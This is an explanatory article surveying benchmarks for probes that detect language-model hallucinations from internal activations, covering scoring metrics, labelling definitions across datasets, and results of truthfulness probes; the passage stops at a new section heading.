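# Benchmarks for Probes That Detect Hallucinations from a Language Model's Activations

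## What is a hallucination probe, and how is it scored?

Large language models sometimes write fluent text that is false or made up, such as a wrong answer to a trivia question or a citation to a court case that never took place. Researchers call this hallucination, though they define the word in different ways. A hallucination probe is a small classifier that uses numbers the model computes internally while processing a piece of text to estimate how likely the text is to be wrong.

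The main advantage of a probe is that it adds little computation. One alternative is to look the facts up, with software that splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for each. According to Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and further calls to a language model. Another alternative is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. This takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as answering once, according to Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. A probe needs no searches or extra answers. It uses a single forward pass (one run of the text through the network), which the model has to make anyway to write its answer. The probe's own arithmetic is negligible by comparison,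 and the probe can flag a word as soon as the model produces it.

The drawback of probes is that they need access to a model's internal signals. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors into black-box methods, which use only the text, gray-box methods, which also use the probabilities the model gave to its words, and white-box methods, such as probes, which use its internal signals. A company's paid interface does not expose those signals, so outsiders can probe only models whose weights they hold, which in practice means open families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Developers can probe their own closed models, and Google has added probes to production deployments of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Outsiders can partly get around the limit with a method described in *Grounding Probes* (2026), which feeds the text to a separate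 open model, the "observer", and probes that model instead. The four observers tested took between 60 and 198 milliseconds, with the larger ones slower.

### Activations and layers

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens to a token's vector in each layer of a transformer, the standard design. An attention block gathers information from the vectors at this and earlier positions and adds the result to the token's vector. A feed-forward block then processes the updated vector and adds its own result:

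vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector that a layer outputs for a token is the token's activation at that layer. Many papers call it a hidden state or a representation. Each token has one activation per layer, so a 200-token answer in a 32-layer model gives 6,400 activations, each typically thousands of numbers long. The model converts the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token.

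This running sum is a sensible place to look for signs of error because, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, the parts of a transformer pass information to one another only through it. Anything an early layer computes must therefore go through the sum to affect the output.

In the models covered here, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation depends only on the text up to that point. The activation at the last token of a question may indicate whether the model is likely to answer correctly. But if the model samples its answer at random and could write either a right or a wrong one, a probe on that activation cannot determine which it will write.

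### From an activation to a probability

Most hallucination probes are linear. A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the bias. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose an activation had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, −2) and a bias of 0.2. The sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the sigmoid of 0.7 is about 0.67. The probe gives the text a 67% chance of being a hallucination.

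To train the probe, researchers collect activations from texts that they have already labelled as correct or hallucinated, and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The language model stays fixed throughout. (In a variant called a LoRA probe, small added weight matrices inside the model are trained as well.)

Probing predates the current interest in hallucinations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews its use for finding out what language models represent, for example by predicting a word's part of speech from its activation. The review cautions that a flexible classifier may memorise its training examples instead of picking up something general in the activations. Earlier researchers checked for this by training probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can fit only by memorising. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels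 than on the random ones, while the gap tended to be small for non-linear probes. The review also cautions that a successful probe shows a correlation between activations and labels, but leaves open whether the model uses the information. This hardly matters for detecting hallucinations, but it matters a good deal for concluding that the model "knows" it is wrong.

Linear probes seem to detect hallucinations about as well as small neural networks do. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares the two on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROC scores never differed by more than 0.01. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

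Hallucination probes fall into three families, which differ in what they learn to predict:

- Truthfulness probes learn to tell true statements or correct answers from false ones, as in the work of Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*.
- Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced, learn to predict from one answer whether the model's answers would scatter over different meanings if it answered the same question many times.
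- Token-level probes, such as those of Obeso and colleagues, give every token its own score, so that they can pick out an invented name or date in the middle of a long answer.

### What a test has to fix

A probe's score depends on several choices that have little to do with the probe. One is whose text the probe judges. The text may be the probed model's own responses, or it may be supplied by the researchers and written by a person or another model. Orgad and colleagues use the model's own responses, so each model gets its own test set, because two models given the same questions will get different ones wrong. The proportion of errors can also differ widely. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, it ranges from 44% for one model to 77% for another.

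Scoring a probe also requires deciding which responses are wrong. Simple text matching may be enough when a reference answer exists. For most of their datasets, Orgad and colleagues count a response as correct if the reference answer appears in it before any wrong alternative. For sentence-length answers, Kossen and colleagues have GPT-4 compare the response with the reference. A long essay has no reference answer, so Obeso and colleagues have Claude 4 Sonnet check names, dates and similar items by searching the web. Orgad and colleagues leave out refusals, and Li and colleagues leave out abstentions, so their scores cover only the questions that a model attempted.

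Researchers also have to choose which token position and layer the probe reads. Kossen and colleagues try two positions, the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. Orgad and colleagues also try the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Obeso and colleagues normally read the layer at 95% of the model's depth, which is layer 30 in a 32-layer model, whereas Orgad and colleagues pick whichever layer does best on validation data, a set of examples kept apart for such decisions. With dozens of layers and several positions to choose from, the best combination will look good partly by luck, so researchers who picked it on the test items would report too high a score.

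Papers differ in these choices, in their prompts, and in how they sample answers. Li and colleagues built their benchmark because such differences make published scores hard to compare. A probe that scores 0.85 in one paper may well do worse than a probe that scores 0.80 in another when both are tested on the same data.

### AUROC

Nearly all of this work reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct item.

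A probe might score three hallucinations at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three correct items at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Matching every hallucination with every correct item gives nine pairs. The hallucination at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct items, and those at 0.6 and 0.3 each score higher than the correct items at 0.2 and 0.1. The hallucination therefore scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. A probe that guesses at random gets about 0.5, and one well below 0.5 tends to score correct items higher than hallucinations.

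AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example would leave the AUROC at 0.78, even though no item would then score above 0.45. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of error. A better-calibrated detector can even have a lower AUROC. In *HalluScan* (2026), the best-calibrated detector had an AUROC of 0.527, barely above guessing, while a detector whose probabilities were far off reached 0.638.

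AUROC also does not depend on how common hallucinations are, since it always compares one hallucination with one correct item. This makes it easier to compare results across models with different error rates, but it is also one reason a high AUROC can mislead.

### Recall at 10% false positives

To use a probe as an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every item that scores above it. Recall is the share of hallucinations that get flagged. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that get flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise both but never lowers either.

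In the six-item example, a threshold of 0.8 gives no false alarms but catches only one of the three hallucinations. A threshold of 0.25 catches all three but also flags one of the three correct items. The probe's AUROC is 0.78 whichever threshold is used, because AUROC in effect averages recall over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. Much of that range is of no practical interest, since few people would accept a detector that flags half of all correct statements.

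Some papers therefore add recall at 10% false positives, which is the share of hallucinations a probe catches when its threshold is set to flag one in ten correct items. On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe of Obeso and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.90 but catches only 72% of the hallucinated items at that false positive rate. Two detectors in their results that do not use activations have almost identical AUROCs on the same answers (0.712 and 0.714), but one catches 30% of hallucinations and the other 39%.

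Even this figure doesn't measure how often a probe's flags are correct. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, object that AUROC gives no information about precision, the share of flagged items that are positive. Precision depends heavily on how common hallucinations are, even when AUROC and recall stay the same. Suppose a probe with 72% recall at 10% false positives checks 1,000 names and dates. If 500 of them are invented, it flags 360 correctly and 50 by mistake, so 88% of its flags are right. If only 50 are invented, it flags 36 correctly and 95 by mistake, so nearly three in four flags are false alarms.

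### Same-dataset tests and transfer tests

Any serious test scores a probe on examples it was not trained on, but tests differ in how closely those examples resemble the training data. In a same-dataset test, the training and test examples come from the same source. Orgad and colleagues, for instance, take 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples from each dataset that is large enough. The test questions share the training questions' format, mix of topics and labelling rule, so a probe can do well by learning a pattern specific to that dataset, such as the model's tendency to get questions about obscure films wrong.

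A transfer test changes the task, the type of text, or the model between training and testing. For example, researchers may train a probe on trivia questions and test it on arithmetic, or train it on short answers and test it on essays. They can't simply move a probe's weights from one model to another, because activations in two models generally have different meanings and often different lengths. When Obeso and colleagues test across models, they keep each probe attached to its own model and have that model read text that another model wrote.

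One table of results can mix same-dataset and transfer scores. Obeso and colleagues train their main probes on long factual answers and on short answers to TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, so their TriviaQA scores are same-dataset scores. Their scores on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems, are transfer scores because the training data included neither dataset. A threshold may also transfer poorly. One set to flag 10% of correct trivia answers may flag 2% or 40% of correct medical statements, even if the probe has a good AUROC on the medical text.

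## What does each benchmark count as a hallucination, and how finely does it label?

A probe learns to predict whatever its training labels mark as hallucinated, and researchers differ in what they mark. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Venkit and colleagues that found 31 frameworks for the term "hallucination". Benchmarks for probes use only a few of these, but they still label ordinary sentences differently. They also differ in how much text each label covers, from one token to a whole response.

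An invented biography of three sentences makes the differences easier to see:

> Ada Lovelace was the daughter of the poet Lord Byron. She published her notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1848. Michael Faraday taught her mathematics.

The first sentence is true. The second has the wrong date, since the notes appeared in 1843. The third contains a false relation between two real people. Lovelace's tutors included Augustus De Morgan, but not Faraday.

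### Nonfactual and unfaithful text

Text is nonfactual if it conflicts with the facts, and unfaithful if it contradicts or goes beyond a source the model had to work from, such as an article to summarise. According to Kossen and colleagues, "hallucination" originally meant "content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source", and its meaning shifted once people began asking language models questions without giving them a source.

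CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, use the older meaning of hallucination, which is judged against a source. They give Llama-2-13B three tasks, each with a source: summarising a news article, continuing a conversation using a given sentence of background knowledge, and describing a restaurant from a list of its attributes. A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In their example, the source says that a man called Deckard can now afford a Nubian goat for his wife, who is named Iran. "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" is therefore intrinsic, while "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed" is extrinsic, even though it is true.

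To produce extra hallucinations among the test items for two of the tasks, they edited the source and left the response unchanged. One response describes Elvis Presley as among the most famous musicians of the 20th century, which the original source supports. They rewrote the source to call him one of the century's least well-known musicians, so the response counted as an intrinsic hallucination even though it was still true. A probe that had learned only to recognise false statements would miss it.

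Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, apply a similar standard to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and puts them in the model's prompt. Their corpus has nearly 18,000 responses from six models. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described businesses from Yelp data, and summarised news. Annotators sorted each hallucination into one of four types:

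- evident conflict, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name
- subtle conflict, where a change of wording alters the source's meaning
- evident baseless information, such as a made-up detail
- subtle baseless information, such as an inference or a sentiment that the source does not back up

A true detail that is missing from the source counts as baseless. Niu and colleagues chose this rule because models often get such details wrong, partly from outdated knowledge, and because RAG applications usually instruct models to keep to the references. The annotators tagged details that may well be true so that other researchers can treat them differently. A second tag marks claims based on blank database fields. If the data leaves a restaurant's WiFi field empty and the model writes that there is no WiFi, that claim counts as a hallucination.

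Under either scheme, the correct labels for the Lovelace biography depend on the source document. If the article gives the date as 1843 and names De Morgan as the tutor, both errors are conflicts. If the article leaves out Byron, the true first sentence is also a hallucination. If the article misprints the date as "1848", the wrong date counts as faithful and gets no label.

### Definitions that need no source

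Without a source, the simplest rule is to call any false statement a hallucination. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes on true and false statements. According to Li and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell's statements cover cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, and also include a set that a language model generated. If we split the biography into statements, their labels would be true, false and false.

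These labels are the same for every model that reads the statements, which makes the data easy to reuse. But they don't show what the model itself would have written. The statement with 1848 in it counts as a positive example even for a model that reliably gives 1843 when asked. A probe can therefore do well on such data by recognising falsehoods in other people's text, which may not be the same skill as recognising the model's own mistakes.

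Orgad and colleagues count any error by the model as a hallucination, including biases and failures of common sense. Their ten datasets therefore cover more than factual questions. In one, the model judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. In another, it works out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too large." A model that takes "it" to mean the suitcase has hallucinated under this definition, though most people would call that a reasoning mistake. Orgad and colleagues chose a broad definition to draw general conclusions about errors from the model's activations, whereas most taxonomies start from how people perceive the errors.

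Their labels also depend on the question. Suppose someone asks who Ada Lovelace's father was and the model replies with the whole three-sentence biography. The reference answer, Lord Byron, appears in it, so text matching labels the response correct despite the wrong date and tutor. If the question were when Lovelace published her notes, the same response would be labeled incorrect.

Kossen and colleagues define hallucinations as content that is both nonfactual and arbitrary. They measure arbitrariness with semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers to the same question have many different meanings.

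The label therefore applies to the question rather than to individual answers. If a model dates Lovelace's notes to 1848, 1843 and 1851 on different tries, all three answers get the high-entropy label, including the correct one, 1843. If it answers 1848 all ten times, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if it answered 1843 all ten times. Semantic entropy can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a consistent correct answer. Orgad and colleagues found consistent mistakes when they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. One of their categories was for questions where the same wrong answer came up at least half the time, with a subcategory for those where the right answer never came up.

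Semantic entropy also suits short answers better than long ones. Two accurate biographies that mention different facts do not imply each other, so they would count as different in meaning, and a biography prompt could have high entropy even if every sampled biography were true. Kossen and colleagues use brief answers and single sentences, where this problem is smaller. They use entropy only to train their probes. When they test the probes as hallucination detectors, they use labels that record whether the model's answer was right.

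Obeso and colleagues look for entities that are wrong or made up, such as names, dates and citations. A language model with web search labels each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and they count the last two as hallucinated. A true but obscure detail can therefore count as hallucinated if the search finds nothing about it. RAGTruth similarly counts true details as hallucinations when the source omits them.

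In the biography, this scheme would mark "1848". How it would label Faraday is harder to predict. The annotating model's instructions require an entity to be both real and correct in its sentence, so the model may mark "Michael Faraday". It may also mark nothing, because Faraday was a real scientist. Or it may mark the whole clause, although its instructions are to pick out only the entity. The data of Obeso and colleagues contain some long spans of this kind, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Obeso and colleagues describe false relations between real entities as the core limitation of their approach, since there is no single invented entity to detect.

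### How much text gets one label

Li and colleagues label whole responses in their benchmark, OpenHalDet. It covers code, tool use and mathematics as well as prose, and they argue that smaller units are hard to define consistently across such different tasks. The three-sentence biography would get a single label, which would not show where the errors are. A biography that was entirely wrong would get the same label.

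Whole-response labels also become less informative as responses get longer. If a response contains 20 details and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 60 details it is about 95%. Niu and colleagues found at least one hallucination in 43% of their responses, and longer responses tended to contain more. A detector could therefore get some of these labels right just by measuring length.

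Splitting a response into claims avoids this. The biography yields claims such as "Lovelace published her notes in 1848" and "Faraday taught Lovelace mathematics", and a fact-checker can reject both without deciding whether Faraday is an invented entity. Obeso and colleagues decided against claims for practical reasons. A probe needs labels on tokens, but the splitting software rewrites the text, so a claim no longer corresponds to particular tokens in the original. A claim also usually takes a full sentence to emerge, which is too late for a detector meant to flag a word as soon as it appears.

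CH-Wang and colleagues have annotators mark the smallest spans that must change for the response to agree with its source. The span is clear for "1848", but the Faraday sentence has more than one small repair. An annotator could replace "Michael Faraday" with "Augustus De Morgan", or replace "taught her mathematics" with "exchanged letters with her". Three annotators mark every response, and a token counts as hallucinated if at least two of them mark it.

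Annotators agree less about spans than about whole responses. In RAGTruth, the two annotators of each response agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on which spans were hallucinated. Even on whole responses, CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators had agreement scores between 0.39 and 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The finest labels are on single tokens, but they are usually less precise than they look. Obeso and colleagues give every token in an entity span the label of the whole span. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong, but "born" gets the same label. To score an entity, they use the highest token score within it. Their mathematics test has no entities, so they score the entire solution. Their essay results are therefore per entity and their mathematics results per solution, even though both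 come from the same probe.

### Refusals

Orgad and colleagues exclude refusals such as "I don't know", which are neither right answers nor fabrications, because they are too easy to classify as incorrect. Their results support this. They trained probes to predict how a model would behave over 30 samples. The AUROC for identifying questions that the model mostly refused was 0.85 to 0.88, depending on the model, compared with 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept repeating one wrong answer. Counting refusals as errors would probably raise a probe's score without making it better at finding false answers.

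Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to label responses as correct, hallucinated or abstaining, and they drop the abstentions. One of the examples they give GPT-4o-mini asks for the core temperature of the planet Kepler-186f, for which the reference answer is "Unknown". The model in the example replies that it lacks the data to determine the temperature, and they label this reply an abstention. A response like this would therefore be left out of the scores, even though it is arguably the best possible answer.

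Obeso and colleagues filtered out explicit refusals for biographies and the medical prompts in HealthBench. They chose well-known court cases for their legal prompts, because models often refused to discuss obscure ones and a refusal contains little to learn from. These choices probably remove some of the prompts about which a model knows least.

Leaving refusals out also makes it harder to compare models. Suppose two models each face 100 questions and answer 60 correctly. On the remaining 40, one model refuses 30 and gets 10 wrong, while the other answers all 40 incorrectly. The first model's probe has only 10 errors to find, compared with 40 for the second, and those 10 are the wrong answers that the model gave instead of refusing.

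The table compares the labeling schemes. Its conditional statements about refusals follow from each benchmark's definition of hallucination and do not describe a filtering step.

| Work | What counts as a hallucination | Unit labelled | Source of labels | Whose text | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell; Marks and Tegmark | A false statement | Statement | Known facts | Mostly supplied statements | Do not arise in supplied statements |
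| Orgad and colleagues | Any error by the model | Answer to a question | Reference answers, mostly by text matching | The probed model's own | Left out |
| Li and colleagues | A response that does not match the reference or adds fabricated facts | Whole response | GPT-4o-mini with reference answers | The tested model's own | Left out |
| Kossen and colleagues | Nonfactual, arbitrary content | Question in training, answer in testing | Agreement among ten sampled answers in training, reference answers in testing | The probed model's own | Ten refusals with the same meaning would give low entropy |
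| Obeso and colleagues | An entity that web search does not support | Entity, with the label copied to its tokens | Claude 4 Sonnet with web search | Mostly the probed model's own | Left out for biographies and HealthBench |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Content that the source does not support | Smallest span, as tokens | Majority of three people | Llama-2-13B's responses, plus human-written ones with an edited text or source | A bare refusal would have no unsupported detail to mark |
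| Niu and colleagues | Content that conflicts with the source or is missing from it | Span, with one of four types | Two people, and a third if they differ considerably | Six models' responses | A bare refusal would have no unsupported detail to mark |

### Why scores under different definitions cannot be compared

The same detector can score very differently on the same text depending on the unit being scored. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B to mark hallucinated spans and measured its F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Its F1 was 78.7% for identifying responses that contained a hallucination, but 52.7% for identifying the hallucinated characters.

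A lower F1 on spans than on whole responses does not have to mean a worse detector, because random guessing also scores lower on spans. For restaurant descriptions, the best probes of CH-Wang and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.90 on responses and 0.56 on spans. Random guessing, tuned to score as high as possible, reached 0.71 on responses and 0.13 on spans. The probes beat guessing by 0.19 on responses and by 0.43 on spans. Guessing scores well on responses because 54% of them contain a hallucination. Flagging every response gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.54, so its F1 is 2 × 0.54 / 1.54, or about 0.70.

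A probe's AUROC depends on what counts as a hallucination, though not on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and 100 incorrectly. When sampled repeatedly, it gives varied answers (high entropy) to 60 of the questions it gets wrong. It repeats the same wrong answer to each of the other 40, and the same correct answer to each of the 100 it gets right. A probe that identified the high-entropy questions perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 at predicting entropy. At predicting errors, it would rank 60 of the wrong answers above every correct one, but the other 40 would tie with the correct ones. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

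The labelling unit also determines which items AUROC compares. When each response gets one label, the probe has to separate bad responses from good ones, and it can do fairly well by recognising obscure topics. If entities are labelled instead, many of the correct items come from the same responses as the errors. A probe that only recognised obscure topics might then give the correct name "Charles Babbage" and the wrong date "1848" similar scores, and so fail to identify the error.

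Papers that use RAGTruth differ in what they count as a hallucination and how finely they label it. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores whole answers, although RAGTruth has word-level labels. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses only the question-answering part and calls a response hallucinated if it contains a marked span of any type, so a subtle inference counts as much as a made-up fact. Li and colleagues also include RAGTruth, but they have the models under test write new responses and GPT-4o-mini label them.

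Results on TriviaQA also depend on different labeling methods. Orgad and colleagues label one answer per question by text matching. Kossen and colleagues label short answers by their word overlap with the reference. Obeso and colleagues sample five answers to each question and keep only the questions where all five are right or all five are wrong. This removes questions that the model gets right only some of the time, whose answers are right or wrong partly by luck, so their version of the test is probably easier for a probe than one that keeps every question.

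## How well do truthfulness probes detect wrong answers on familiar tasks?

In early tests of truthfulness probes, researchers wrote simple statements, about half of them false, had a model read them, and trained a probe to tell the true ones from the false ones. Later tests have the model answer questions and use the probe to find its mistakes, which is closer to how a probe would work in practice.

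### Statements supplied by researchers

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 about general science. For every topic except general science, they took true values from a table and made false statements by swapping in a value from another row, for example changing "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" to "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the science statements and their opposites, and two people checked them.

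SAPLMA is a small neural network probe with three hidden layers that reads the activation at a statement's last token. It was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning topic-specific facts. At the best of the five layers tried, accuracy averaged 71% on OPT-6.7B and 83% on Llama-2-7B, where guessing would give 50%. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. OPT-6.7B was only about 54% accurate when prompted with a few labelled examples to label the statements itself.

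A probe could do well on such statements by measuring how plausible they sound. Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed the datasets in *The Geometry of Truth* to rule this out. They used statements simple enough that the models were very likely to have the relevant knowledge, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". Two sets compare numbers, one using "larger than" and one "smaller than", with 1,980 statements each. Other sets negate the city and translation statements with "not", or join two city statements with "and" or "or" (1,500 of each). Marks and Tegmark also adapted three messier collections from earlier work, with 1,200, 4,450 and 31,960 statements.

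The negated statements help show whether a probe detects truth or only plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and the model's log probability is 0.95 for the ordinary translation statements but −0.89 for the negated ones, so a probe that tracked only probability would tend to label the negated ones backwards. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind. Probes trained on the number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the translation statements correctly on Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, but those on the 7B model generalised less well.

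They also tested whether the models use the information that a probe finds. Their simplest probe takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

They added this direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. On Llama-2-13B, the effect was 0.85 when the direction was computed from the city statements and their negations. A logistic regression probe trained on the same data had similar accuracy on the test statements but an effect of only 0.33. An accurate probe may therefore rely on a direction that has little influence on the model's output.

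### From supplied statements to the model's own answers

Marks and Tegmark excluded question answering, and Azaria and Mitchell's random swaps could produce falsehoods that a model would be unlikely to generate. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, give the example "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" from the SAPLMA data. A model's own errors are usually more plausible, because the model selected those words over the alternatives.

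Azaria and Mitchell found lower accuracy, between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, when they tested SAPLMA on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. The threshold was part of the problem, since the probe classified about 70% of the sentences as true when only 49% were. Choosing a new threshold on 30% of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71% at the best layer. The best AUROC was 0.76.

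Servedio and colleagues reproduced SAPLMA's original results and then made the test harder. They first replaced the random false values with false values that the model gave a fairly high probability. The original Llama-2-7B probe then averaged 74% at its best layer, down from 83%. Next, they had the models answer each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only questions that a model got right about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged 56% to 59%.

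This second test is unusually strict because each question has roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Recognising that a question is hard therefore doesn't help a probe here, although it does on the many benchmarks that use one answer per question.

### Ten question-answering datasets

Orgad and colleagues, who first posted their results in October 2024, ran the broadest same-dataset test of truthfulness probes covered here. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, and the "Instruct" version of each, which has further training to follow instructions. The models gave free-form answers of any length, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

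Five of the ten datasets consist of factual questions: TriviaQA, Natural Questions with a Wikipedia passage supplied, a set of questions about film roles, and two versions of HotpotQA, with and without supporting documents. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts. The other five datasets cover arithmetic word problems (Math), film reviews (IMDB), whether one sentence follows from another (NLI), and what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande and Winobias). Winobias pairs a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" is the developer, but a model that follows the stereotype will choose the designer.

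The datasets usually had 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples. Two were smaller. Winobias had about 1,500 of each, and Math had about 2,000 for training and 650 for testing. Orgad and colleagues checked their text-matching labels by hand and found them accurate in almost all cases. The exception was Natural Questions, where matching missed some correct answers, so they used a language model to judge the answers.

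### Exact answer tokens

Earlier probes usually read the last token of the response or the last token of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues argue that both are poor choices for long answers. If a model replies, "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city..." and continues for another sentence, only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. The prompt's last token comes before the model names a city, and the response's last token comes after a lot of text unrelated to which city it named.

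Orgad and colleagues call the tokens of "Hartford" the exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. Simple rules find these tokens when a task has a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, the software first searches the response for the reference answer. If it is not there, Mistral-7B-Instruct tries up to five times to extract the short answer, which must appear word for word in the response. They drop questions for which this fails. They then try probes on the first and last tokens of the answer and on the tokens just before and after it.

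This procedure uses the reference answer, which a detector in real use would not have, so a language model would have to locate every answer. That seems feasible, since each of the four models extracted the answers from 95% to 99% of its own responses in a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The software also finds most correct answers by matching and most wrong ones by prompting a model. If the two methods cut answers off at slightly different places, a probe might use that difference to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

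The table gives AUROC on three of the datasets. The first row shows the best of the twelve scores that Orgad and colleagues computed from the response's probabilities or logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities). The second row uses the model's own verdict on whether its answer is true, and shows the better of two versions.

| Detector | Mistral-Instruct, TriviaQA | Mistral-Instruct, Winobias | Mistral-Instruct, Math | Llama-Instruct, TriviaQA | Llama-Instruct, Winobias | Llama-Instruct, Math |
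|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probability or logit score | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe to the answer token raises its score in all six columns. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct, it rises from 0.71 to 0.85. Across the ten datasets, the answer-token probes for the two Instruct models score between 0.75 (HotpotQA with documents) and 0.97 (film reviews).

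Probes outperform output probabilities less consistently on the two base models, which lack instruction training. On TriviaQA, the answer-token probe scores 0.84 on base Mistral-7B, against 0.85 for the lowest probability among the answer's tokens. On base Llama-3-8B, both score 0.82. On NLI with base Mistral-7B, an average of the answer's logits scores 0.93, against 0.88 for the best probe. Someone who can already read token probabilities may gain little from a probe on some models. The probes also lose much of their advantage when tested on a different kind of task.

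### How much comes from the question alone

The probe at the end of the question runs before the model writes anything, yet on TriviaQA it performs about as well as the best probability score. On Winobias it reaches 0.82 with Mistral-7B-Instruct, perhaps because the errors are concentrated in sentences that go against a stereotype, and this is already apparent from the question.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested in *Masked by Consensus* whether predicting a model's correctness from the question alone depends on anything specific to that model. They trained probes to predict one model's correctness from another model's activations on the same question. With Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the other model's activations worked about as well as the model's own on mathematics for all three models, and on factual questions for two of them. Pairs of models were both right or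 both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that learned which questions are hard for one model would also do well on another.

Ashuach and colleagues then scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still gave none on mathematics. Activations at the end of a factual question seem to hold some information about what that particular model can recall, but much of a question-only probe's score reflects difficulty that models share. These results do not explain the further gain from reading the answer token, because the experiment used only the questions.

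### Which errors are predictable

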